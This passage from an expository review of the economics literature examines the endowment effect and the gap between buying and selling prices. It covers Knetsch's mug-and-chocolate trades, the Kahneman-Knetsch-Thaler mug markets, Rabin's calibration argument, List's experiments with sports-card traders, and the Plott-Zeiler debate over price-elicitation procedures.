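When the good is a lottery ticket, the whole gap can come from loss aversion lowering the buying price. Chapman and colleagues derive this from a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people value an outcome for itself and also compare it with every outcome they expected. The owner of a ticket with an even chance of paying $10 or nothing would sell it for $5, its expected value, however loss averse he or she was, because keeping the ticket also carries a risk of disappointment. A buyer with a λ of 2.25, who cared as much about the comparisons as about the money itself, would pay only about $3.08.

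### Trading mugs for chocolate

The simplest experiments don't involve money. In an experiment Knetsch published in 1989, students in one class received a coffee mug as payment for filling in a short questionnaire. Afterwards, the experimenters showed them a bar of Swiss chocolate and offered to trade it for the mug. A second class started with the chocolate and could trade it for a mug. A third class chose between the two at the start.

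| Class | Number of students | Left with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the mug | 76 | 89% |
| Free choice | 55 | 56% |
| Started with the chocolate | 87 | 10% |

The free choice shows that tastes were fairly evenly divided, so about half of each of the other classes should have wanted to trade, but only about a tenth did. Differences in wealth cannot explain this, and there was no price to haggle over. The mug could not have been attractive as a prize either, since everyone in the class had one.

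Even these dramatic percentages do not require strong loss aversion. Under the theory, a student with a mug trades only if the chocolate is worth more than λ times as much as the mug, and a student with chocolate trades only if the reverse is true. Eleven percent of the first class and 10% of the second met these conditions. The remaining 79% would have valued neither item at more than λ times the other. For two inexpensive gifts, a λ well below 2 might produce that result. A mild reluctance to bother with an exchange might also produce it, so the experiment is better evidence that ownership matters than of how strong loss aversion is.

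Another of Knetsch's experiments measured indifference curves. He gave some people five pens and others $4.50, and then made each person a series of offers, such as a dollar for one of the pens. At the end he picked one outcome at random for each person, either a trade they had accepted or keeping what they started with. The average curves of the two groups crossed, because people who started with pens put a higher money value on them than people who started with cash. Indifference curves can't cross in standard theory. These came from different people, but Knetsch had assigned them to the groups at random, so the groups' preferences should have been similar on average.

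Kahneman and colleagues concluded that ownership mainly makes giving something up more painful, as the loss aversion account requires, rather than making the thing more attractive. Their evidence came from an experiment in which George Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class of 63 and tokens for an unspecified gift to the other half. Everyone ranked the attractiveness of six possible gifts and then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. The pen owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did, but 56% of them chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others.

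### The mug markets

Some economists suspected that the endowment effect would disappear in a market where people could learn from experience. Buyers commonly understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they would accept, and students in an experiment might do this out of habit even when it gained them nothing. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) designed the markets in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* to test this objection.

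In the first experiment, 44 economics students at Cornell University began by trading tokens. The experimenters privately told each student how much cash they could redeem a token for, from $0.25 to $8.75, and gave half of the students a token. On a form listing possible prices, owners marked whether they would sell at each price and the others marked whether they would buy. The experimenters then found the price at which the number of willing buyers matched the number of willing sellers.

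Next, every other student received a Cornell mug, which the university bookstore sold for $6, and the class traded mugs in the same way for four rounds. The experimenters announced the price and number of trades after each round. At the end, they picked one round at random and carried out its trades for real money. Four more rounds followed with boxed pens.

If ownership does not affect value, about half the mugs should change hands. A random handout will give mugs to only about half of the students who value them most, and the rest of those students should buy mugs from owners who value them less. With 22 mugs, this means about 11 trades.

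The table gives the results of this experiment and three similar ones, with the rounds in order.

| Students | Item | Trades expected per round | Trades made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 |
| 44 | Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 |
| 44 | Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |
| 38 | Tokens | 10, 10, 8 | 10, 9, 7 |
| 38 | Mugs | 9.5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| 38 | Folding binoculars | 9.5 | 4, 4, 3, 3 |
| 26 | Tokens | 6.5 | 5 |
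| 26 | Pens | 6.5 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 74 | Tokens | 18.5 | 15, 16 |
| 74 | Mugs | About 18.5 | 6, 4, 4, 8, 8 |

Across the four experiments, students made 91% of the expected trades in tokens but only 31% of the expected trades in goods. They traded few goods because owners typically asked for more than buyers would pay. In the first experiment, the median mug owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median buyer would pay at most $2.25 to $2.75.

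As a control, students traded tokens under the same rules as the mugs, so confusion about the form, the effort of trading or a general habit of bargaining should have reduced trade in both. Loss aversion should affect only the mugs, because their owners can't subtract a cash value from the price. A token is a claim to cash, so its owner can do that subtraction and see a net gain, like someone offered $6 for a $5 bill.

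Kahneman and colleagues saw no sign that students learned to set equal buying and selling prices, but their figures are slightly less clear. In the class of 74, the ratio of the median selling price to the median buying price fell from 3.8 in the first mug round to 1.8 in the last two, although it stayed between 5 and 6 in the class of 26. Four or five rounds in one afternoon are also a weak test of the effect of experience, and people who trade for a living may behave differently.

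The market rules also let a student whose offer happened to set the price gain by exaggerating. This might have seemed more worthwhile with mugs, whose value to other people was uncertain. A further experiment with 59 students removed this incentive by drawing the price at random from a list. A seller who would accept $5 then has nothing to gain by asking for $6. If the price drawn is above $6, the seller gets that price either way, and if it is $5.50, the seller misses a good deal by asking for $6. The students still made only 6 of an expected 14.5 trades, with a median selling price of $5.75 and a median buying price of $2.25.

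Face-to-face bargaining gave a similar result. The Coase theorem holds that when bargaining costs nothing and a good is a small part of people's wealth, who owns it first doesn't affect who ends up with it. To test this, the experimenters put students in 35 pairs and gave one member of each pair a chocolate bar for winning a simple game. The other member got a ticket worth $3 to them and $5 to their partner. Twenty-nine pairs agreed on a price for the ticket, which left the would-be chocolate buyers with cash to spend. The pairs then bargained over the chocolate. The theorem implies that about 17.5 bars would change hands, but only seven did.

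Kahneman and colleagues called this an "instant endowment effect" because the students had owned the goods for only minutes, too short a time to grow fond of them. In informal pilot tests, the effect seemed more consistent when people were handed the object than when they were promised it for later. The researchers expected the effect to be most certain for things that people own for use and can't easily replace. For example, they predicted that many winners of Wimbledon's ticket lottery would attend the matches and turn down offers well above the most they would have paid for a seat.

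### Sellers, buyers and choosers

Kahneman and colleagues added a third group, called choosers, because a gap between selling and buying prices does not by itself show which side causes it. Sellers had a mug and stated the prices at which they would give it up. Buyers stated the prices at which they would buy one with their own money. Choosers had no mug and stated, for each price on a list, whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of cash.

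Choosers and sellers face the same decision in terms of final wealth, because each goes home with either a mug or the cash. The only difference is that sellers think of the mug as theirs. If sellers ask for more, the reason cannot be that the mug made them richer, because choosers received a gift of equal worth. A lack of cash cannot be the reason either, because no one in either group has to pay for anything.

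We can also use the choosers' price to estimate loss aversion directly, both for mugs and for money. In the derivation above, a chooser's price is g, a seller's price is g multiplied by the λ for mugs, and a buyer's price is g divided by the λ for money. Dividing the sellers' price by the choosers' price therefore gives the λ for mugs, and dividing the choosers' price by the buyers' price gives the λ for money.

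Kahneman and colleagues ran the experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University and with 117 at the University of British Columbia, where they left the price tags on the mugs. Franciosi and colleagues repeated it at the University of Arizona with neutral instructions. They suspected that words such as "buy" and "sell" encourage people to bargain, so they described every decision as a choice and left out the word "price". The first two rows of the table give medians and the third gives means.

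| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers | λ for mugs | λ for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Arizona, neutral wording | $5.36 | $3.88 | $2.19 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

At Simon Fraser, the choosers' price was close to the buyers', and nearly the whole gap came from owners' reluctance to sell. Kahneman and colleagues stressed this result, which fits their view that buyers do not feel a payment as a loss. Their British Columbia figures fit this view less well, because choosers there valued the mug at 75% more than buyers did. In Arizona, buyers' reluctance to pay was larger than owners' reluctance to sell.

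All three Arizona groups still differed significantly from one another, so an endowment effect remained when the instructions did not mention selling, but it was considerably smaller. Franciosi and colleagues did not attribute the whole reduction to their wording, because the students and experimenters were also different. The three samples support loss aversion for mugs, with a λ between 1.4 and 2.3, and support loss aversion for money spent more than the 1991 article suggested. These estimates depend on the theory being correct, because sellers who ask for more than $3.50 because the shop charges $6 would produce the same numbers.

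### The size of the gap for other goods

The gap is often wider for goods other than the mugs and pens used in experiments. According to *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026), Horowitz and McConnell's 2002 meta-analysis of many earlier studies found that selling prices were on average about seven times buying prices. Tunçel and Hammitt updated this work in 2014. Both meta-analyses found large ratios, especially for goods that people do not normally trade in a market.

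This average ratio can be misleading because a few very large values raise it a lot. Nine studies with a ratio of 2 and a tenth with a ratio of 52 would average 7. Very large ratios do occur, and they depend strongly on how people are asked. In David Brookshire and Don Coursey's study of a public good, the ratio of mean prices was 77 when people answered hypothetical survey questions and 6.1 in the first laboratory auction that could lead to real payments.

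Ratios for ordinary consumer goods are smaller. *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) notes that the ratio frequently exceeds 2 even when people have a financial reason to answer truthfully. In the paper's own experiment, 36 owners of a university water bottle wanted a median of £4 for it and 40 buyers offered a median of £1, while the campus shop charged £6.99. The paper also combines 13 studies in which buyers and sellers had both seen the market price. On average, both groups valued the good below that price, and buyers valued it about 0.8 standard deviations lower than sellers did.

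Loss aversion as strong as people show in gambles can explain many of these figures. A selling price twice the buying price requires a λ of 2 if people don't feel payments as losses, and about 1.4 if they do. A ratio of 4 requires a λ of 4 or 2, and a ratio of 7 requires 7 or about 2.6. Loss aversion of this strength can't explain the answers to Thaler's questions about the risk of death, which would require a λ between 3 and 10 even if people felt both the added risk and the payment as losses.

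Defenders of the theory can reply that people are more averse to losing some things than others. This is reasonable, since the theory doesn't require the same λ for safety as for mugs. But if λ can differ for every good, the size of the gap can't be used to test the theory. Charles-Cadogan similarly objects that a fixed λ doesn't explain why the gap would shrink in larger or more familiar transactions, and proposes a model in which λ changes with the size of the trade.

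Kahneman and colleagues did not attribute the largest gaps between selling and buying prices to loss aversion alone. They thought that bargaining habits probably contributed to many of them, and that people who demand huge sums for the loss of a public good may be objecting to selling it at all. They claimed that owners and buyers still value a good differently when an experiment removes these influences. List (2020) reviews the later literature in *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem* and reports that it has confirmed some of their conclusions and refuted others. One result is awkward for the theory: in surveys of 4,000 American adults, Chapman and colleagues found a clear gap between selling and buying prices for lottery tickets, but little sign that it was wider among people who were more loss averse in gambles.

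## The standard economic account: wealth, substitutes and market experience

The survey by Chapman and colleagues doesn't rule out explanations of the price gap that don't involve loss aversion, and the standard economic account already offered one. In this account, people have a single set of preferences over total wealth and the goods they might own, and these preferences don't depend on what they start with. People who become poorer may take different risks, and those who give up something irreplaceable may want a great deal of money for it, but neither reaction requires a special dislike of losses. The account also covers saving, insurance and trade with one theory, whereas much of the evidence against it comes from students choosing between small or imaginary sums.

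### A curve that bends at present wealth

According to Wakker, Friedman and Savage's 1948 article became famous as the first serious attempt to explain detailed findings about risk by the shape of the utility curve. Their curve flattens at low levels of wealth, steepens in the middle and flattens again at the top. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach (2005) explain what this shape implies in *Ready to Take Risks?*. Poor people avoid small risks but take some large gambles that could make them rich. People in the middle accept every small fair bet but turn down some large ones. The wealthy avoid small risks but take some large ones that involve losses.

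A curve of this kind can reproduce both of Williams's answers. With the stated probabilities, those answers made the step from −200 to −100 worth 20, the step from −100 to 0 worth 80, and the step from 0 to +100 worth about 43. For a person with 1,000, utility is then 0 at a final wealth of 800, 20 at 900, 100 at 1,000 and about 143 at 1,100. The curve gets steeper between 800 and 1,000 and flatter above 1,000, like the upper bend in Friedman and Savage's curve.

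The curve has to bend near this person's present wealth, but the reason could be ordinary. Someone who spends most of their money on rent and loan payments might lose their home if they lost 100, and losing another 100 might do less harm.

The problem appears with a person who has the same curve but is 100 poorer. For this person, the first choice leads to the same levels of final wealth as the second choice did for the richer person.

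| Present wealth | Choice | Final wealth if they don't gamble | Final wealth if they gamble | Chance of 1,000 that Williams's subjects required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Second | 900 | 800 or 1,000 | .20 |
| 900 | First | 900 | 800 or 1,000 | .65 |

On the curve above, the poorer person should accept a 20% chance of winning 100 against an 80% chance of losing 100, a bet that loses 60 on average. If this person asks for a 65% chance of winning, as Williams's subjects did, the utility of 900 must be 65 rather than 20, and a single curve cannot have both values.

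The published figures from Williams's experiment don't show how the same people would have answered with 100 less, so they don't establish that anyone contradicted themselves. A defender of the standard account can say that poorer people have different utility curves, perhaps because their commitments are smaller. This explanation works for lasting differences in wealth but not for money someone has just received. In Kahneman and Tversky's problems with imaginary bonuses of 1,000 and 2,000, the majority choice reversed even though the final amounts were the same and the bonuses hadn't changed anyone's commitments.

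Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach found a similar shift with real money when they asked students to choose between a gamble and its expected value. Students in the loss condition had earned cash in a quiz several months earlier, so most felt they had already spent it and were risking their own money. When the chance of the worse outcome was 20% and the amount at stake was €12, 29% gambled for a gain and 62% to avoid a loss. With 21 students in each group these percentages are rough, but the direction was the same for all seven amounts tested. One curve can't produce this pattern if people behave similarly over a range of wealth. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach thought this similarity likely but did not test it directly.

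### Small bets and absurd consequences

Matthew Rabin raised a more general problem in 2000. If someone refuses small favourable bets because their wealth curve flattens, it must flatten so fast that they would also refuse extraordinarily good large bets.

Suppose that a person would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at any level of wealth, and that their utility curve never gets steeper as wealth rises. Let the last $100 they own be worth 1 unit of utility.

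1. The person refuses the bet, so the next $110 is worth at most 1 unit.
2. The curve flattens, so the last $100 of that $110 is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a unit.
3. The person would still refuse the bet if $110 richer, so the following $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
4. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before. All the money in the world therefore adds at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …, which comes to 11 units.
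5. Losing $1,100 costs at least 11 units, because each earlier $100 is worth at least as much as the last.

This person would turn down an even chance of losing $1,100 or winning a billion dollars.

The assumption that the person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth is doubtful, since a millionaire might happily take it, but the argument also works with a much weaker assumption. If the person would refuse the small bet only until he or she was about $11,000 richer, the same steps show that he or she would refuse to risk $1,200 for an even chance of $1 million.

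People do refuse such small bets when the money is real. Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette offered 42 people an even chance of winning 8 Swiss francs or losing 5, and 27 declined. If value is linear in gains and in losses, and probabilities are undistorted, a λ above 1.6 explains these refusals without implying absurd choices about large bets. But Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Thaler showed that loss aversion also needs an extra assumption, that people consider the bet in isolation. Someone who combined it with the ordinary ups and downs of their income would rarely be near the point where gains turn into losses, and would probably accept.

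Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, prove that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that depart from expected utility, so changing the assumption about how people weight probabilities does not by itself solve the problem. The assumption that people evaluate final wealth therefore looks more suspect than the assumption that they weight utilities by probabilities.

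Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach apply Rabin's argument to risk seeking instead of risk aversion. If people like small fair bets throughout a range of wealth, their utility curve must steepen throughout that range, so they should also like large fair bets within it. In the experiments, 92% of 24 students preferred a 20% chance of €3 to its expected value of 60 cents, but only 17% preferred a 20% chance of €90 to a sure €18.

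### Expected utility of income

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that Rabin's argument refutes only the version of expected utility theory in which outcomes are levels of final wealth. The theory requires people to weight the utilities of outcomes by their probabilities, but those outcomes can also be income, meaning the amounts won or lost. Ariel Rubinstein also defended this broader use of the term "expected utility theory". If outcomes are income, we can't infer how someone values a prize of $1 million from their refusal to stake $100 against $110, because the refusal depends only on the utilities of −$100 and +$110 at each level of wealth.

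The reply is logically sound and also accounts for Williams's figures, since people can attach the same four utilities to losing 200, losing 100, no change and winning 100, however rich they are. But a curve with a steep section just below zero amounts to loss aversion, as Cox and Sadiraj accept when they call loss aversion consistent with expected utility theory. Rabin would not call such preferences expected utility, and neither would Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, Roberto Serrano and Oscar Volij. The income version and prospect theory then differ mainly over probability weighting.

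Defining utility on income also brings back the question of the reference point. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach discuss an example based on a point of Rubinstein's. A woman with €1,000 must choose between losing €20 for certain and a 20% chance of losing €100. Just before she decides, someone hands her €100. If she counts it as wealth, she is choosing between losses. If she counts it as income, she is choosing between a sure gain of €80 and an 80% chance of gaining €100. Her preferences at each level of wealth don't determine how she will count the €100. This wouldn't matter in a theory of final wealth, because her possible final wealth is the same either way.

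### When selling prices should exceed buying prices

The standard account has more to offer on goods. An owner who has a mug and $1,000 is slightly richer than a non-owner with $1,000, and richer people usually value things more. In 1976, Robert Willig worked out how much this could matter when the price of a good changes. His results imply that, as an approximation,

WTA − WTP ≈ ηA²/m,

where A is what the change is worth to the person, m is income, and η is the percentage by which the person buys more of the good when income rises by 1%. If a mug is worth $5 to a student with an income of $10,000 and η is 1, the gap is a quarter of a cent.

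Alan Randall and John Stoll extended the analysis in 1980 to goods that come in fixed quantities, such as a public park. List (2011) explains in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* that η is then replaced by the income elasticity of demand for the good divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other things can take the good's place. Economists had generally understood Randall and Stoll to mean that the gap would still be small. Hanemann (1991) argued in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that this was a mistake, because the ratio becomes very large when a good has hardly any substitutes.

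This can't explain the mugs, which have plenty of substitutes. Robert Sugden showed that, in the standard account, a person's selling price for a good equals what the same person would pay for it if richer by that amount. Owners who sell at their lowest price are exactly as well off as before, so with the extra money they would pay the same price to get the good back. Income could therefore account for the median selling price of $5.75 and buying price of $2.25 in the mug experiment with randomly drawn prices only if an extra $5.75 made a typical student willing to spend $3.50 more on a mug, an implausibly large effect.

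A unique public good is a more favourable case. Suppose someone with an income of $40,000 lives beside the only lake in the region, and their utility at income y is −40,000/y, minus c if the lake is polluted. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, and even unlimited money would add only 1 unit to the utility of $40,000.

| Harm from pollution (c) | Most they would pay for a clean lake | Least they would accept for a polluted one | Ratio |
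|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | $396 | $404 | 1.02 |
| .50 | $13,333 | $40,000 | 3 |
| .75 | $17,143 | $120,000 | 7 |
| 1 | $20,000 | No amount is enough | – |

The result in the last row extends beyond this example. *Loss of Substitutability* shows that imperfect substitutes can produce an infinite selling price in the standard framework, whereas the paper's loss aversion model gives a finite one. So someone who says that no sum would make up for losing the lake may have ordinary preferences.

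But the first row is a problem for the account, because most people in surveys offer modest amounts. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, reports that the median ratio in Horowitz and McConnell's survey of 50 studies was 2.6, much lower than their average. If a person with $40,000 would pay $40 to protect a wetland and a ratio of 2.6 came from income alone, the selling price would be $104. By Sugden's relation, a rise in income of about a quarter of 1% would have to raise the person's offer from $40 to $104. This would require a good with almost no substitutes, and it is hard to see why someone would pay so little for such a good. Adamowicz, Bhardwaj and Macnab (1993), in *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that having a substitute available narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Substitution seems to explain part of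 the gap for some public goods and almost none of it for consumer goods.

Knetsch gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and let them trade it for the other, but most kept what they had received. The students only had to say which good they preferred, and List points out that such a ranking controls for both income and substitution effects. Defenders of standard preferences therefore need another explanation for why so few students traded, and the most promising is the students' lack of market experience.

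### Traders at sports-card shows

The economist John List ran an experiment, published in 2003, at sports-card shows, where some visitors trade constantly and others hardly ever do. He gave people one of two pieces of sports memorabilia, chosen at random, for filling in a survey, then offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Only 6.8% of people with below-average trading experience did, compared with 46.7% of those who made at least six trades a month.

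List also asked for buying and selling prices. Inexperienced people wanted an average of $18.53 to sell and offered $3.32 to buy. Experienced people wanted $8.15 and offered $6.27, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The advantage of experienced traders might have been limited to goods whose prices they knew. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, therefore used mugs and chocolate to test more than 375 people at a marketplace. Inexperienced consumers again behaved as prospect theory predicts, while those with a lot of market experience behaved largely as the standard theory predicts. Knowledge of card prices can't explain this difference, which appeared mainly among owners. List reported that experienced traders were more willing to give up what they had.

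A weakness of these comparisons is that people who feel little attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become traders. List had seen the effect weaken among people who gained experience between two visits, but they had chosen how much to trade. The 2011 paper addresses this by assigning trading experience at random.

In September 2007, List recruited 60 people at a show near Chicago who normally made no trades. Everyone received one item and could exchange it for another. Half of them then got a parting gift of cards and memorabilia worth about $25, chosen to interest the dealers at the show. This half also earned a ticket in a lottery with a $500 prize for each trade they made over the following months. List repeated the exchange experiment with different goods in December and February.

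| Share who exchanged their item | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade between visits | 10% (3 of 30) | 34% (10 of 29) | 55% (16 of 29) |
| Not encouraged | 13% (4 of 30) | 11% (3 of 28) | 21% (6 of 29) |

This is the best evidence that experience itself makes people more willing to trade. Only two people dropped out completely, and List found that the result held even if he assumed that all the missing people had behaved in the way that would weaken it most. He was more cautious about the cause, because the samples were small and people the experimenter had rewarded for trading might have thought they were supposed to trade again. The second worry is serious, because the design can't distinguish people who no longer mind losing an item from people who have picked up a habit of saying yes.

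### Whether traders stop minding or stop expecting to keep things

Kőszegi and Rabin's model, which can explain the price gap for lottery tickets, dates from 2006 and takes the reference point to be what people recently expected to have, rather than what they own. Someone who ends up with c after expecting r has the utility

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

Here m is the ordinary value of an outcome, and μ adds a feeling of gain or loss, multiplying gains by a weight η (unrelated to Willig's η) and losses by ηλ. If people expect several possible outcomes, the actual outcome is compared with each one, and each comparison is weighted by the probability of that expected outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin also require expectations to be realistic, so people can expect only choices they would make given those expectations. If several sets of expectations meet this condition, people adopt the one they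 like best.

The theory offers a different interpretation of List's traders. In the earlier example, the mug is worth $4 as a gain and λ is 2.25, so losing it feels like a loss of $9. For simplicity, we count only gains and losses relative to expectations and assume no loss aversion for money. An owner who expects to keep the mug asks $9, and a buyer who expects to go without it offers $4. If both are instead experienced traders who expect an even chance of going home with a mug, each gain or loss gets half the weight. Having the mug then feels like a gain of $2, and going without it feels like a loss of $4.50. Having the mug rather than not is worth the sum, $6.50, to both of them, so their prices are equal even though their loss aversion is unchanged.

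In this example the selling price falls by $2.50 and the buying price rises by the same amount. List's experienced traders differed from inexperienced people much more in their selling price than in their buying price. In the 2003 experiment, their selling price was $10.38 lower and their buying price $2.95 higher. List's 2011 paper cites another experiment in which the selling price was about $17 lower and the buying price $2 to $4 higher. A weaker aversion to giving up goods fits these figures better than changed expectations alone, although people with different amounts of experience may also differ in how much they like sports memorabilia. List suggests a third possibility, that people overestimate how much giving something up will hurt and that trading corrects the mistake.

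Direct tests of expectations have produced conflicting results. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave 45 people a mug and flipped a coin to decide whether they would have a 10% or a 90% chance of being able to exchange it for a pen. Of those with a 10% chance, who therefore expected to keep the mug, 77% chose to keep it, compared with 44% of those with a 90% chance. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, point out that the result reversed among another 63 people, who could not see that the chances were random. Of these, 38% of those with a 10% chance chose to keep the mug, compared with 71% of those with a 90% chance. These people may have taken their chance of an exchange as a hint about what the mug was worth.

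Heffetz and List tested expectations without ownership. They put a mug and a pen in front of each of 102 people, who tossed a coin to determine which item was assigned to them. Some had a 99% chance of receiving that item and a 1% chance of choosing freely. For the rest, the probabilities were reversed. Heffetz and List used a quiz to check that everyone understood. People tended to choose the assigned item, but those who were almost certain to get it did so no more often than the others. In a second experiment with 434 people, the differences were small and often in the opposite direction to an expectations effect. Expectations alone therefore reproduced none of Knetsch's very large effect. They might still matter once somebody owns the item, which would reconcile this result with Ericson and Fuster's first result.

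The theory does better with gambles. It predicts that people who expect a gamble will be nearly risk neutral when offered a sure amount instead, and that people who expect a sure amount will be risk averse when offered a gamble. Sprenger tested this with 136 students. Half compared a fixed gamble with various sure amounts, and half compared a fixed sure amount with gambles that had various probabilities of winning. Students in the second group were three to four times as likely to be risk averse. Sprenger concluded that people took whichever option stayed fixed as their reference point. The result supports the general theory but contradicts the rule that people adopt the expectations they like best, which predicts no difference between the groups.

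Williams probably used the second format, with a fixed sure amount and a varying probability. If his subjects took the sure amount as their reference point, the theory implies they would require a (1 + λ)/(3 + λ) chance of the better outcome, assuming that η is 1 and that money has a linear value. With a λ of 2.25 this is .62, close to the .65 they asked for in the first choice. But the theory also gives .62 for the second choice, where they asked for .20, because the reference point moves down by 100 along with the outcomes. If they instead used their present wealth as the reference point in the second choice, the same assumptions give .50, and explaining .20 would still require diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting.

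## Explanations of the price gap without loss aversion

Kőszegi and Rabin changed the reference point but kept loss aversion. Other researchers doubt that loss aversion explains much of the gap between selling and buying prices. Participants may misunderstand how the experiment sets the price, or bargain out of habit. They may also compare the price with what shops charge, or keep what they have because they see no good reason to trade.

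### Misunderstanding how the price is set

Experimenters who want people to state their prices honestly often use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Sellers state the lowest price they would accept, or buyers state the highest price they would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. Sellers sell if the drawn price is at least as high as their stated price, and buyers buy if it is no higher than theirs. All trades take place at the drawn price.

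Suppose a mug is worth exactly $5 to a buyer. The table shows what happens if the buyer bids too little, the right amount or too much.

| Price drawn | Bid of $4 | Bid of $5 | Bid of $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | Buys, gains $1.50 | Buys, gains $1.50 | Buys, gains $1.50 |
| $4.50 | Misses a gain of $0.50 | Buys, gains $0.50 | Buys, gains $0.50 |
| $5.50 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys, loses $0.50 |
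| $6.50 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

A bid of $5 is never worse than any other bid and is sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to sellers, as in the earlier mug experiment with randomly drawn prices.

But the penalty for getting this wrong is small. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, a bid that is $1 too low changes the outcome only one time in ten and then costs an average of 50 cents, so the mistake costs 5 cents on average. Even a $3 mistake costs only 45 cents on average. People who misunderstand the rule are therefore unlikely to discover their error in a few rounds.

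Many people misunderstand the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott asked people to state a selling price for a card worth exactly $2 in cash, and only 16.7% asked for $2. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) ran new tests, reported in *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, and found a share of 7.9%. Sellers who think they will receive the price they ask have a reason to ask for more than the card is worth, and buyers who think they will pay their own bid have a reason to bid less. These mistakes would produce a gap between selling and buying prices even among people with no loss aversion.

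Plott and Kathryn Zeiler had earlier tested this idea with mugs. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), they noted that experimenters had taken various precautions against confusion without agreeing on which ones mattered. Plott and Zeiler therefore combined them. They explained with numerical examples why an honest price is best, and taught people to find their own price by starting with a low amount and raising it. People bought and sold lottery tickets for real money in 14 practice rounds before they priced a mug. They collected their earnings in envelopes from someone in another room, so the experimenter never learned who had earned what.

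Plott and Zeiler found the usual gap when they followed the procedure of Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, but not when they used the full set of precautions. They also found no gap when people priced the mug before the paid practice rounds, so the practice does not seem to have been essential. They concluded that the gap does not reflect a basic feature of people's preferences.

Changing so many things at once makes it hard to tell which one mattered. A commenter on *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, an online discussion of the paper, pointed out that the buyers also had mugs in front of them. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* argues that having an object in hand, rather than legally owning it, makes going without it feel like a loss. If so, loss aversion may have raised the buyers' prices as well as the sellers', closing the gap without any reduction in loss aversion.

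Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a significant and persistent gap for lottery tickets under the same procedures. Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds had also shown a gap for lottery tickets, but their 2005 paper did not include those results. Isoni and colleagues suggested that the mug gap might have disappeared because people had received a cash fee for turning up and spent it more freely than their own money.

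Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory* that nobody had tested the cash-fee idea in the obvious way, by adding a fee to the original mug experiment. They also argued that the lottery rounds were only training and could not test the endowment effect. Some of the practice "lotteries" paid a guaranteed sum, so the correct price was obvious. About 23% of the prices Isoni and colleagues collected for these were wrong, compared with about 3% of Plott and Zeiler's.

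Plott and Zeiler also found odd prices for the larger, risky lotteries. In the data of Isoni and colleagues, 14% of buying prices but only 2% of selling prices were at or below the lowest possible payoff, while 4% of buying prices and 7% of selling prices were at or above the highest. Plott and Zeiler suggested that being a seller makes people expect the better outcome and being a buyer makes them expect the worse one, so the same ticket would seem more valuable to sellers than to buyers.

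This is possible, but it is no longer a misunderstanding of the pricing procedure. It would also have to explain less extreme answers, because more than four-fifths of the prices were strictly between the two payoffs. Lack of practice is not a convincing reason to dismiss the lottery results either, because the mug gap was absent even when people priced the mug before the paid practice.

Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate the mug result. Confusion also does not easily explain the original mug markets, because Kahneman and colleagues found that students traded cash tokens under the same rules almost as often as they should have. Those students only had to answer yes or no to each price on a list, which is probably easier than naming a single best price, so confusion may matter more in experiments that ask for one number.

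### Asking high and bidding low

People can understand the procedure and still ask high and bid low out of habit, as they would in ordinary bargaining. Kahneman and colleagues thought the token markets ruled out this explanation for the mugs. Their argument is good but not decisive. The owner of a $5 token can easily see that refusing $5.50 is a mistake, but the owner of a mug has no such figure to check against, and habit may have more influence when people are unsure what something is worth.

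Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020), in *The Endowment Effect*, separated ownership from selling by asking some owners what they would pay to keep an object. People arriving at the laboratory found a college-branded pen at their desk. The experimenters told two groups that the pen was theirs and had them use it for a dull task. They told a third group to leave the pen alone and do the task with a pencil. Afterwards, one group of owners stated a selling price. The other owners learned that they would lose the pen unless they paid for it, and stated how much they would pay. The third group stated a buying price.

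In the earlier example, where a mug is worth $4 as a gain and λ is 2.25, loss aversion predicts that owners would pay up to $9 to keep the mug if they treat the payment as a forgone gain. If they treat the payment as a loss, λ applies to both the mug and the money, so they would pay only up to $4.

| | Money spent is a forgone gain | Money spent is a loss |
|---|---|---|
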